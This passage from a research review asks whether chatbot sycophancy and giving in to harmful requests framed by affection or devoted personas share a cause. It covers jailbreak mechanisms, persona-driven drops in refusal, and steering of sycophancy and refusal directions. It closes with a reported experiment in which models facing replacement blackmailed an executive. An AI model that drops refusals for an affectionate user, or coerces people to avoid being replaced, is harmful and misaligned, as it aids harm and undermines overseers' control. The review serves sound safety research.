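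OpenAI's account is the most direct evidence for the first premise, because the reward included approval from the users themselves, not from separate judges. But it is a company's early explanation of its own mistake. OpenAI had changed several things together, and it gave no comparison with an otherwise identical version trained without the user ratings. If the explanation is right, it also complicates the premise, since one part of the reward had been restraining sycophancy while another encouraged it. OpenAI did not report whether the updated model refused fewer harmful requests, and it is a separate question whether complying with such requests is a form of sycophancy at all.

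### AI judges and written principles

One objection is that much of this evidence is out of date. Developers now use AI judges and written principles for much of the work human raters once did, and take specific measures against sycophancy. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Another method, consistency training, teaches a model to respond the same way with and without added pressure in the prompt.

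Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that written prohibitions avoid rewarding a model for pleasing the user. When judges choose the better of two answers, they weigh accuracy, tone, detail and much else at once, and a model can easily learn to agree with the user instead of improving its answers. A prohibition on giving instructions for making a weapon, by contrast, poses a yes-or-no question that doesn't depend on how pleasing the answer is. Cheng's main example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a list of principles.

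The argument is plausible for clear prohibitions, but Cheng offers no new experiments. Cheng says that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences, citing Sharma and colleagues. But they found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, including two Claude models, and GPT-4 was the least swayed by a user's suggested answer. Cheng also accepts that helpfulness and tone are hard to define through prohibitions. A developer would still need to judge which answers are more helpful or better in tone, and a judge can easily mistake agreement for either quality.

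Principles can also describe what an answer should do, and an AI judge may interpret them in a way that rewards agreement. The Meta researchers tested this with 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because AI judges applying them were likely to favour sycophantic answers. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked a Claude Opus model to write a marking guide for each value. Its guide for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

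The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with an AI judge that followed each guide, and trained it again with a guide that favoured the opposite value. For all 20 values, the model agreed inappropriately more often when the guide emphasised the value than when it favoured the opposite. The average difference grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps to 2.95 points after 1,000, which is consistent with training gradually magnifying a small reward gap. But the final rates were 39.9% with the emphasised values, 36.9% with their opposites and 37.9% with a neutral judge, so most of the model's sycophancy did not come from the guides. When the researchers chose 20 values at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. AI feedback can therefore introduce pressure to agree, but the experiment doesn't show that it usually does, or how large the effect is in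 commercial models.

### How sycophantic recent models are

The same researchers measured how much sycophancy remained in 14 chat models, the newest of which were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their test set, SycoDrift, contains 3,298 messages written to draw agreement. They counted an answer as inappropriate agreement only if the model failed to challenge a claim that called for correction, so agreeing with a user who was right did not count against it. An AI grader judged the answers and matched the majority of human labels on 92% of the 299 examples in the main check.

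Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models given no information about the user beyond the message itself. Chat models generally go through some form of preference training, so this wide range suggests that the details of the training matter more than whether it is used. A model that agrees inappropriately nearly half the time is much better evidence of a general disposition to please than one that almost never does, although the test can't show which stage of training was responsible.

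On average, the models also agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages in which the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those in which the user seemed most open to it. The common account would predict this, since disagreeing with a closed-minded user is more likely to displease them. But a model that had learned from human writing that people avoid arguing with stubborn companions might behave the same way.

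Information about the user added to the effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. Without a profile, a long conversation that revealed things about a user raised the rate by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversation came from a different user. An equally long exchange about mathematics, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so length alone was evidently not the cause. This matters for claims about relationships that develop over long conversations. However, these conversations were written in advance, and the models wrote only the last reply.

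SycoDrift also labels each message with one of seven kinds of pressure, including flattery and emotional pressure, but most messages mix several kinds. When two other AI judges read a sample without the labels, they agreed that the labeled kind was the dominant one in only 23.3% of cases. The results therefore can't show whether a model gives in more to a user's distress than to a user's persistence.

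## Whether giving in to a harmful request is a form of sycophancy

A chat model that answers a harmful request presumably pleases the user at the expense of good judgement, which counts as sycophancy by the broad definition. But behaviours that fit this definition can have different causes. A shop assistant who flatters a customer may want to be liked, while one who sells alcohol to a child may only have forgotten to ask the child's age. The second and third premises of the common account require that the same tendency causes a model both to agree with a user's mistake and to give up a refusal.

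### Agreement, praise, self-image and compliance

Suppose a developer has trained a model not to predict the winner of a basketball tournament. If a user names the wrong team as last year's winner and the model goes along with it, the model has agreed with a false statement. If it calls the user a brilliant judge of talent, it has praised them. If the user has bet the rent money and asks whether their partner is wrong to be angry, and the model says only that the user's excitement is understandable, it has protected the user's self-image. If the user asks who will win this year and the model makes a prediction, it has complied with a request it should have refused. Compliance differs from the other three because the user may have expressed no opinion or feeling.

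Most research on sycophancy has studied models agreeing with users. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the sycophantic behaviours they studied by whether the behaviour concerned the user's position or the user as a person, and by how openly the model expressed it. Forty-four covered models that openly contradict a correct, checkable answer to side with the user. Only 12 covered open praise, and five covered quieter ways of sparing the user's feelings, such as leaving out criticism.

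The same researchers asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but one expert's ratings poorly predicted another's. The average rating was 1.74 for unwarranted praise and only 0.21 for deferential language. Complying with a harmful request was not among the 24 behaviours. The nearest was reflecting the user's stance even when it conflicts with ethical judgement, which applies only when the user has a stance. So although 88.7% of the experts agreed that RLHF or similar preference learning is the main cause of sycophancy, we can't infer from their answers what they think causes jailbreaks.

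Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, developed a test for the protection of self-image, which they call social sycophancy. They start from Erving Goffman's concept of face, the image of themselves that people want others to accept. A model can protect a user's face in four ways that the test measures:

- Validation means affirming the user's emotions and perspective.
- Indirectness means giving vague suggestions where clear guidance is needed.
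- Framing means accepting the user's assumptions without questioning them.
- Moral sycophancy means taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

For validation, indirectness and framing, the score compares a model with people who answered the same prompts:

S = average of (m − h)

Here m is 1 if the model's answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and h is the same for the human answer. A score of zero means the model shows the behaviour as often as people do. On 3,027 requests for advice, the 11 models validated the user in 72% of answers, compared with 22% for people. The models were indirect in 84% of answers, compared with 21% for people, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%.

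A high score could mean a model has different moral standards from the people it is compared with. To check this, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 conflicts from an internet forum where readers judge who was in the wrong, and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other side. In 48% of the pairs, the models told each side it was not in the wrong, which a model with unusual but consistent standards would not do.

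The concept of face offers a decent argument for calling harmful compliance sycophantic. A refusal implies that the user has asked for something improper, and complying avoids that insult. But if that is why a model complies, its behaviour should depend on how much a refusal would hurt. Researchers could test this by sending the same harmful request from a user who would plainly be humiliated by a refusal and from one who says either answer is fine. A model that complied equally often with both might simply have weak refusal training.

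### Competing objectives

An older paper, *Jailbroken* (2023) by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, argues that safety training can fail because a model has competing objectives. Developers train it to be helpful and follow instructions, and separately train it to refuse certain requests. These objectives usually don't conflict, but a jailbreak makes them conflict, and sometimes the model complies. This explanation doesn't require the model to seek approval. The models of 2023 are out of date, but the explanation still applies to any model that learns both objectives. Ackles and Whitson explain the early success of the DAN persona in much the same way.

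Preference training could be the cause under both explanations, since judges reward helpful answers as well as agreeable ones. The explanations differ over whether the model learned to carry out instructions or to win the user's approval, either of which a devoted persona could exploit.

A simple formula shows why it is hard to tell which. Suppose that three influences add up to the logarithm of the odds that a model complies:

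log-odds of complying = h + a − s

Suppose the log-odds that a model complies are h + a − s, where h is the pull towards helpfulness, a is the pull towards approval and s is the strength of refusal training. In an invented example, a plain request has h = 1, a = 0 and s = 3, so the log-odds are −2 and the model complies about 12% of the time. Suppose a devoted persona raises this to 50%, or log-odds of 0. The persona might have added 2 to h, because it contains a lot of instructions, or 2 to a, because the model now seems likely to lose the user's love by refusing. Either change would produce the same 50% compliance rate.

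Suppose the developer removes the sycophancy, so that a is always 0. Compliance then falls back to 12% if the persona had worked only through approval, stays at 50% if it had worked only through instructions, and falls to 27% if it had added 1 to each. The premise that approval can outweigh refusal training is therefore a claim about the size of a, and measuring how often a persona works doesn't show how large a is.

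In these terms, Wang, Zou and Wu's results with Qwen models suggest that *a* was small for plain harmful requests and larger for emotional ones. But the emotional requests also urged the model to comply, which probably raised *h* as well.

There is some evidence that sycophancy can lead to misbehaviour beyond agreeing with users. According to Ye and colleagues, Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained to seek approval in simple interactions could go on to seek reward in more strategic ways, and that standard harmlessness training did not reliably prevent this. However, gaming a reward is different from complying with a user's harmful request.

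Consistency training is meant to help with both sycophancy and jailbreaks, as the title of *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) indicates. This is limited evidence of a shared cause, because teaching a model to ignore irrelevant wording could reduce both problems even if the wording affects agreement and refusal for different reasons.

### Making models warmer

A more direct test is to make a model more sycophantic and see whether it also refuses less. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did something close to this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They collected 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to make the chatbot's replies warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama 8B, a small open model, to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

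The researchers tested each model before and after this training on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. When the user expressed sadness, the difference between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.

Warm models were also more likely to accept a user's mistake. When users stated a false belief, the warm models had an error rate 11 percentage points higher than the originals. Sycophancy explains only part of this, because the gap was already about 7 points when users stated no belief. The false belief added only about 4 points.

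To test whether warmth caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but after adjusting for length, their error rate was still 6.99 points higher than the originals'.

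On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the warm and original models refused at similar rates. This result matters most for the common account because, if agreement and harmful compliance came from a single tendency to please, the training that made the warm models more sycophantic should also have made them refuse less often.

The training data weakens this conclusion. The researchers drew equally on six categories of conversation, one of which consisted of refusals. They included the refusals so that training would not accidentally teach the models to stop refusing. The warm models were therefore trained on refusals written in a warm voice. The experiment shows that a model can learn warmth and still refuse, but not what would have happened without those examples.

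The researchers also left the harmful requests in the refusal test unchanged, although they added sadness and affection to the factual questions. The test therefore doesn't show whether a warm model would refuse a distressed or loving user less often. Wang, Zou and Wu's results suggest that the difference between plain and emotional requests matters.

The factual questions provide some evidence against the premise that relational framing works by putting approval at stake. Besides sadness, the researchers tried messages expressing closeness to the model and messages expressing admiration or deference. Closeness did not significantly change the difference in errors between warm and original models, and admiration narrowed it to 5.24 points. If warm models made mistakes to keep the user's approval, one might expect closeness and admiration to widen the gap more than sadness does, since a close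 or admiring user has approval to withdraw and a sad user has offered none. The results look more like a habit of comforting people than an attempt to keep their approval. However, a model that comforts sad users with falsehoods might not comfort them with harmful help.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons for the trade-off. People who write warmly often soften the truth, so models may learn from human text to do both together, or human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness. Only the second reason fits the explanation claim. The warmth training involved no preference judgements, but the models had already gone through their developers' usual training.

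The researchers also made three models warmer with a system prompt instead of training, which is closer to how a devoted persona works. The effects were smaller and less consistent, but when users stated false beliefs, performance dropped by up to 14 points in the Qwen model and 12 in the larger Llama model. The prompts asked for warmth, not love or dependence, so a devoted persona might have a larger effect or a different one.

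### Directions inside the model

Researchers can also look for a shared cause inside the model. As a model processes text, it represents its current state at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. To find how it represents a behaviour, researchers can average the activations from examples that show the behaviour, average those from examples that don't, and subtract:

w = average with the behaviour − average without it

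The result, w, is called a direction. Suppose a model had only two numbers in its list. If they average 3 and 1 when it agrees with a falsehood, and 1 and 1 when it doesn't, w is (2, 0). Adding a multiple of w while the model is writing, which researchers call steering, increases the first number and leaves the second unchanged. If steering makes the model agree with more falsehoods, the direction has some causal role in agreement.

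Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used this method to compare sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. They asked about simple sums and facts, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when no one suggested an answer, so ignorance alone could not explain why it then repeated a user's wrong answer. For praise, they added flattering sentences to prepared answers.

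The cosine between two directions is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. In the early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 it had dropped to about 0.07. Apparently the model first represents agreement in general and only later distinguishes agreeing with a truth from agreeing with an error. The cosine between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout.

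Steering confirmed that sycophantic agreement and praise can be changed separately. When the researchers strengthened sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B, the model agreed with more false claims but praised users about as often as before. They could also increase praise with little effect on agreement, and they found the same pattern in two smaller models.

The common account assumes that a single desire to please lies behind many behaviours. Agreement and praise are more alike than either is like helping with a crime, so the account has a problem if even these two work separately in a trained model. Training to please could still explain these behaviours. If judges liked both praise and agreement, they would have rewarded both, and the model could have learned each as a separate habit. But it would then be much less safe to assume that a model with one habit has the other, or that removing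 one removes the other.

Vennemeyer and colleagues did not study refusal. A 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, had already applied similar methods to refusal in open chat models. The useful experiment would be to steer a model towards sycophancy and count how often it refuses.

Persona vectors make this easier to attempt. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract such a vector from just a plain-language description of a trait, such as evil or sycophancy. Researchers then choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect, and can strengthen or suppress the trait without retraining the model. Separate vectors for evil and sycophancy don't show that the traits are independent, because changing one may still affect the other.

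If approval-seeking causes harmful compliance, steering a model towards sycophancy should make it refuse less often, especially when a request comes with affection. Steering it away from sycophancy should make a devoted persona less effective as a jailbreak. Researchers would need to check that the model gave more usable harmful answers as refusals fell, since heavy steering might only garble the output. Directions for emotions such as love or fear would also be worth testing, because they might change refusals without changing how readily the model agrees with the user.

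### How far a model will move

Even if sycophancy and harmful compliance have the same cause, a model's tendency to seek approval may be too weak to make it give a harmful answer. Helping someone do harm is a much larger step than agreeing that a user's favourite film is good. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested how the size of such a step affects moral opinions.

The researchers gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas to answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and recorded the probability each model gave to each answer. Then they reminded each model of its answer, argued for a different one, and measured the probabilities again. A model that valued agreement for its own sake would move towards any position someone argued for.

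When the argument was for a position one or two points away, most of the models typically moved between 30% and 50% of the distance. When it was four or more points away, they moved between 7% and 24% and put almost no probability on the exact position the argument supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a particularly clear limit at about four points. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and gave more ground to distant positions.

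To check whether distant positions had simply come with worse arguments, the researchers had another model rate the arguments for persuasiveness and clarity. Controlling for these ratings changed the results little. But the pattern did not hold for factual questions, so it may be specific to moral judgement.

By analogy, a model with firm refusal training starts far from helping with harm, and ordinary agreeableness might not move it that far. This counts against a simple version of the premise that approval outweighs refusal training. But the analogy is limited, because the dilemmas had defensible answers on both sides and no one arguing with the models claimed to love them. The models also still shifted slightly towards distant positions, so a conversation that proceeds in small steps might move them further than a single request.

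Wang and Koch also varied who supposedly held an opinion, and found that models generally gave most weight to opinions presented as their own earlier answers. This could matter for devoted personas, which often give the model an invented past. A model might go along with such a persona mainly to stay consistent with what it has supposedly said and felt, rather than to win the user's approval.

### Relationship advice and the second answer

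Devoted personas usually involve more than one exchange, so it matters whether sycophancy grows as a conversation goes on. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) used the ELEPHANT categories to study this in advice about romantic relationships. They wrote 300 short descriptions of problems such as jealousy, poor communication and fear of commitment. They phrased each as a statement, a conditional, a question and a command, then wrote a second version of all four in which the user assumed they were in the right. They put the resulting 2,400 prompts to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and asked "Are you sure?" after each answer.

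The grammatical form made no systematic difference. Whether the user assumed they were right mattered more, but mostly in the second answer. By the researchers' own scoring, GPT-5 Mini accepted the user's premises in its first answers 68% of the time on average for neutral prompts and 70% when the user assumed they were right. In its second answers, the figures were 67% and 95%.

The follow-up question had different effects on different kinds of sycophancy. Both models mostly became less validating and less vague. GPT-5 Mini also became less likely to challenge the user, which the researchers counted as a rise in moral sycophancy. Depending on the wording, it challenged the user in 17–31% of first answers and 12–25% of second answers. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 28–38% of both first and second answers. In its second answers, Gemini accepted the user's premises more often for five of the eight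 wordings and less often for three.

Choi and colleagues conclude that models become more likely to accept a user's premises and moral stance as a dialogue progresses. Two answers per conversation are too few to support that conclusion, especially as the moral change was almost absent in one of the two models. The scoring is also uncertain, because Claude 3 Haiku, which they chose as their best automated judge of framing, recorded a slight fall for most of the GPT-5 Mini wordings, where the human scores mostly rose. The changes also can't be attributed to growing intimacy, since "Are you sure?" expresses doubt, not affection.

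Data from real use also link sycophancy to user pushback. Ye and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Users who pushed back may have been discussing more contentious subjects, so the pushback itself might not explain the difference.

Accepting the user's framing is probably the form of social sycophancy that matters most for a devoted persona. A user who sets up this persona asks the model to assume that it loves them and that refusing them would be a betrayal. A model that rarely questions premises might accept both. It could still refuse, but it would first have to notice that the second premise is false, since someone can love their partner and still turn them down.

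### Comparing sycophancy and jailbreaks across models

If sycophancy and giving in to harmful requests share a cause, the most sycophantic models should also be among the easiest to jailbreak with affection. Researchers could test this by measuring both in a large number of models, but little published work seems to do so. People tend to argue for a shared cause by pointing out that chat models are sycophantic and can be jailbroken, but both could be true of the same models for unrelated reasons.

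The result would depend on how the researchers measured sycophancy. Ye and colleagues note that SycEval, which tests whether a model abandons its answer when a user disputes it, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. If Gemini turned out to be easy to jailbreak, sycophancy would look like a plausible cause under SycEval but not under ELEPHANT. Similarly, OpenAI said it had made GPT-5 less sycophantic, yet GPT-5 still scored as substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

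Researchers should compare models by how much compliance rises when they add affection to a harmful request, because some models, such as Gemini 3 Pro in Kowal and colleagues' test, rarely refuse even the plain version.

Even a strong correlation between sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests could mislead, because a more careful developer may reduce sycophancy and strengthen refusals through separate work on each. Older models would then tend to be worse at both, and the two would correlate without one causing the other. A weak correlation would also be ambiguous, since a developer might have fixed one problem and neglected the other.

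Comparing versions of the same model that differ only in how sycophantic they are would help, especially if done for many models. Wang, Zou and Wu did this for three models, all from the same family. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm and original models make similar pairs, and a fairly easy next step would be to test those pairs on harmful requests from sad, admiring and devoted users.

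## Other explanations for why a relationship changes the answer

If researchers ran that test and the warm models refused devoted users less often than the originals did, sycophancy would be one possible reason, but the warmth training might also have made the models better at playing a lover or quicker to trust people. At least four other mechanisms could explain why relational framing lowers refusals, and none of them requires a learned tendency to please. They can work together, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the rest.

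### Playing a character

On the role-play explanation, a chat model complies because it is continuing a character. Given a devoted persona, the model predicts what a devoted person would say next, and such a person might well agree to the request. Refusing is part of the assistant character, so it weakens when the model stops playing the assistant.

The theory comes from Murray Shanahan and colleagues. As Ackles and Whitson summarise it, a model has many possible characters available at the start of a conversation, and each exchange narrows the range. On this view, a jailbreak makes a different character more likely rather than releasing a hidden personality that safety training had locked up. But the theory is a way of describing models and doesn't predict how far a particular prompt will move a model from its usual character.

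In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), some of them at Anthropic, found a way to measure that distance. They had open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families each play 275 roles, such as a reviewer, a bard and a ghost. For each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under five different prompts. Another model checked which answers were in character. The researchers then averaged the role-playing model's activations to get one point for each role.

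Next they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from roles such as consultant and reviewer to roles such as bard and ghost. The model's default assistant character was close to the consultant end. The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly:

v = average activation as the default assistant − average activation across the other roles

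A model's position along v shows how closely its current state resembles its usual assistant state. In Gemma, "romantic" was among the five roles furthest from the assistant end of the main direction. A lovesick persona might therefore move that model far from its assistant character, although "romantic" may have suggested someone more like a poet than a romantic partner.

The axis also has some causal role in refusals. Lu and colleagues tested personas written to be likely to comply with harmful requests, and the models gave harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of trials, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a persona. Steering the models towards the assistant end greatly reduced harmful answers, mostly by leading them to offer harmless alternatives rather than refuse. But many of these personas had harmful aims or beliefs, such as extremism, so a loving character might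 not have the same effect.

### Drifting out of the assistant character

Models can leave the assistant character without a jailbreak. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Requests for help with coding and writing kept the models near their usual position, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them well away from it. The largest departures followed messages such as disclosures of emotional vulnerability and demands that the model describe its own experience.

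A model in a long, affectionate conversation may be responding mainly to the latest affectionate message rather than to a slow build-up. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The history could still matter indirectly, since people write differently to a companion they have known for weeks.

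To test whether this distance leads to harmful answers, the researchers combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to make 2,750 conversation openings, then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The model tended to give more harmful answers the further an opening took it from the assistant end, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance therefore accounted for only about 15% to 27% of the differences between openings (the correlation squared). The character also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

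Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, similarly found that role-play made models safer when the persona was benign and less safe when it was malicious. The models sometimes noted a risk in their written reasoning but complied anyway. Qin and colleagues explain this with Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, which describes how people excuse conduct they would normally condemn. The most common excuse was a moral justification, followed by disregard for the consequences. A devoted character could presumably use love as a justification.

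If role-play is the main cause, the character's morals should affect the answer as well as its devotion. Two personas could be equally afraid of losing the user, but one would do anything to keep them and the other would never help anyone cause harm. A simple approval-seeking explanation predicts similar refusal rates for both, since they risk losing the same approval, while role-play predicts that the second will refuse more often.

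Ordinary tasks could also help distinguish between these explanations. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, Qwen was playing a broker of illegal financial information and kept giving unethical answers. After several requests for practical explanations, it moved back towards the assistant end and refused the next harmful request in half of the trials. If the same happened with a devoted persona while the imaginary relationship stayed unchanged, role-play would be a better explanation than fear of losing approval.

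A model's position on the axis can't show by itself whether sycophancy explains its answer. A model could give in to please the user while still behaving like an eager assistant, which would favour the sycophancy explanation. But Lu and colleagues also attribute Qwen's answers to sycophancy in a conversation where it had moved far from the assistant end and was reinforcing a user's delusions. Sycophancy and movement away from the assistant end can therefore occur together. Their users were simulated, and the models were smaller than leading commercial ones and did not reason before answering.

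### Copying how people treat their families

The imitation explanation is that a model, in learning to predict human writing, may also have learned that relatives tend to get what they ask for. In novels, for example, people hide a brother from the police or lend money to a cousin they don't trust. The word "sister" might make agreement more likely simply because the word and agreement often appear together in human writing. Unlike role-play, this explanation doesn't require the model to leave its assistant character.

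The evidence is indirect. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same main dimensions of character in a Gemma base model, which had only been pretrained, as in the chat version. Base models steered towards the assistant character more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpers. The assistant character therefore seems to draw on people described in the pretraining data, and its treatment of relatives might come from the same source.

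Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their chat versions. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the models' internal states. The probes already worked on the base models, and chat training did not systematically improve their accuracy. However, in all 18 pairs, chat training strengthened the internal changes that favour words of refusal. Developers therefore seem to have taught these models to act on a distinction they already represented. But Weng and colleagues did not test whether base models treat relatives more leniently.

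Researchers could test this by giving base models matched texts in which a sister or a stranger asks for the same thing. Base models don't reliably refuse as an assistant would, so the researchers would need to compare the probabilities of helping and declining. The earlier formula for preference training shows what should happen next. If every helpful answer to a prompt earns one reward and every refusal earns another, then:

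log-odds of helping after training = log-odds before + (reward for helping − reward for refusing) / β

Here β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. If the rewards don't depend on the relationship, training shifts the log-odds for the sister and the stranger by the same amount, so the gap between them stays the same.

In an invented example, a model helps a stranger 73% of the time and a sister 86% of the time, which are log-odds of 1.0 and 1.8. Training lowers both log-odds by 4, so the model now helps the stranger 5% of the time and the sister 10%. The difference shrinks from 13 percentage points to 5, but the gap in log-odds is still 0.8, and imitation could explain all of it. If the trained model instead helped the sister 27% of the time, the gap would be 2.0, and training must have added 1.2 of that.

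Sycophancy is only one possible explanation for the added part. The judges may have rewarded help for the sister because her request seemed more innocent. Supervised fine-tuning could also have widened the gap, so researchers would need to test the model after each stage of training.

### Relationships as evidence of good intentions

A relationship can make a harmless purpose more likely. Suppose half of the people who ask how to get into a locked email account have a good reason, and they are three times as likely as the others to say the account belonged to their late father. Among the people who mention a late father, 75% would then have a good reason. A model that helped them more often would be responding sensibly, at least until dishonest users learned to tell the same story.

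This explanation fits claims about family better than it fits devoted personas. Telling a model that it adores the user gives it almost no information about why the user wants an answer. The explanation also fits poorly with the earlier finding that models refused violent requests less often when the intended victim was an intimate partner, since a request isn't more innocent when the victim is a partner.

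*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to test it. The researchers examined activations in three small open chat models at two points in the input. At the end of the user's message, the activations mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. At the end of the formatting text that follows, they mainly reflected whether the model was going to refuse. The researchers found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

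They then checked that the directions did different things by asking the models whether harmless prompts could cause harm. The correct answer was no, and steering along the refusal direction generally didn't change it, but steering along the harmfulness direction made the models start to answer yes. The harmfulness direction therefore changes how the model judges a request, while the refusal direction mostly makes it decline.

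Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness measure to jailbreaks that had succeeded. It classified 42%, 65% and 75% of the persuasion prompts as harmful in the three models. The figure was at least 91% in every model for one of the other two kinds of jailbreak, and ranged from 54% to 100% for the other. Persuasion sometimes made a request register as harmless, but in many cases the model still represented the request as harmful and complied anyway. The researchers did not report separate results for affection.

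Researchers could apply the same measurements to a devoted persona. If the persona made the model represent the request as less harmful, that would support inferred innocence. If harmfulness stayed high while refusal weakened, the model would be complying with a request it still represented as harmful. That would count against inferred innocence but fit sycophancy, role-play and bundling equally well.

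The harmfulness direction comes from comparing harmful requests with ordinary ones, which differ in subject as well as intent. A model might represent a subject as dangerous but the person asking as trustworthy, so researchers would also need to measure how it represents the user's purpose.

Behavioural tests suggest that models often comply with requests they can recognise as wrong. In *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests*, Meguimtsop and Acuna (2026) asked eight models to help with research misconduct. When asked directly whether the most disguised requests were misconduct, the models recognised 91% of them, but they refused only about a third when simply given the requests. The 91% figure somewhat overstates their ability to recognise misconduct, because they also labelled about a quarter of legitimate requests as misconduct. The researchers also point out that asking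 a model about a request separately doesn't reveal what it represents while carrying out that request.

Models sometimes recognise that a request is harmful and help anyway, and how often they do so varies greatly by subject. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports that open-weight models both recognised the harm and gave guidance in 4% of cases involving trafficking, compared with 79% of those involving surveillance. These requests didn't depend on a loving relationship, so the problem is evidently more general.

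### The rest of the prompt

A long persona prompt contains much more than affection. The one that Ackles and Whitson studied also includes instructions and worked examples, which might cause most of the change in the model's answers. This bundling explanation is hard to dismiss for any persona that researchers have tested only as a whole.

Meguimtsop and Acuna's method would help here. They identified nine features that might affect refusals, such as whether a request states the user's motive, and rewrote requests to change one feature at a time. Turning an instruction into a question about whether the action was acceptable had the largest effect, raising refusals from 52% to 88%. Part of this increase may come from the change of task, because a model can answer the question by saying no. Still, if a devoted prompt gave orders and its control asked questions, the difference in grammar alone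 could easily be mistaken for an effect of affection.

Changing one feature at a time can also miss how features interact. Suppose a plain request is refused in 90 of 100 trials, and adding a love story, a set of examples, or both reduces this to 50. Removing either one from a prompt that contains both changes nothing, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. With four features, testing every combination takes 2⁴, or 16, prompts. The researcher should also replace the love story with an equally long story about colleagues instead of deleting it, since length might have an effect.

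### A theory that links sycophancy and hostility

Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, treats sycophancy as part of a larger pattern. The term "Hofstadter–Möbius loop" comes from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010*, in which contradictory orders turn out to be why a spaceship's computer tried to kill its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Hryszko argues that training contains a similar contradiction, because preference training rewards a model for pleasing users while training against attacks rewards it for suspecting them. The model therefore learns to treat the user as a source of both reward and danger. It is normally sycophantic but may turn to coercion when pleasing people no longer protects it.

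Hryszko compares this with disorganised attachment, in which a child both seeks comfort from a caregiver and fears them. The comparison is about behaviour and doesn't require the model to have feelings.

The experiment tested only part of the theory. Four models from 2024 and 2025 played an assistant with access to a company's email, where each found plans to replace it and evidence of the chief executive's affair. Depending on the trial, the model received a description of itself as a trusted colleague, a statement that staff doubted it, or neutral facts about the company. Hryszko ran 200 trials for each combination of model and description and recorded how often the model used blackmail or another form of coercion.

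Gemini 2.5 Pro used coercion in 41.5% of neutral trials but only 19% of those that described it as trusted. The rate under distrust was 37.5%, not significantly different from the neutral rate, although distrust should have increased it. The other three models used coercion in at most 7.5% of trials under any description, too rarely to show a clear effect, but their written reasoning did change. For example, when Claude Opus 4 was described as trusted, the share of trials in which it wrote about leverage or bargaining fell from 80% to 40%.

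The trust description also told the models that no one was testing them, so the drop in coercion might not be due to trust alone.

A further 600 trials with Gemini varied whether it could write private notes before acting. Trust reduced coercion by 22 percentage points with notes available and by 7.4 points without them. Hryszko concludes that the model needs to reason at length for trust to have its full effect. But the two reductions differ by 14.6 points, with a standard error of about 9 (calculated from the reported rates), so the difference could easily be due to chance. Gemini also used the notes in 27% of trials when it was described as trusted, compared with 70% when it wasn't, which doesn't fit well with longer reasoning being responsible.

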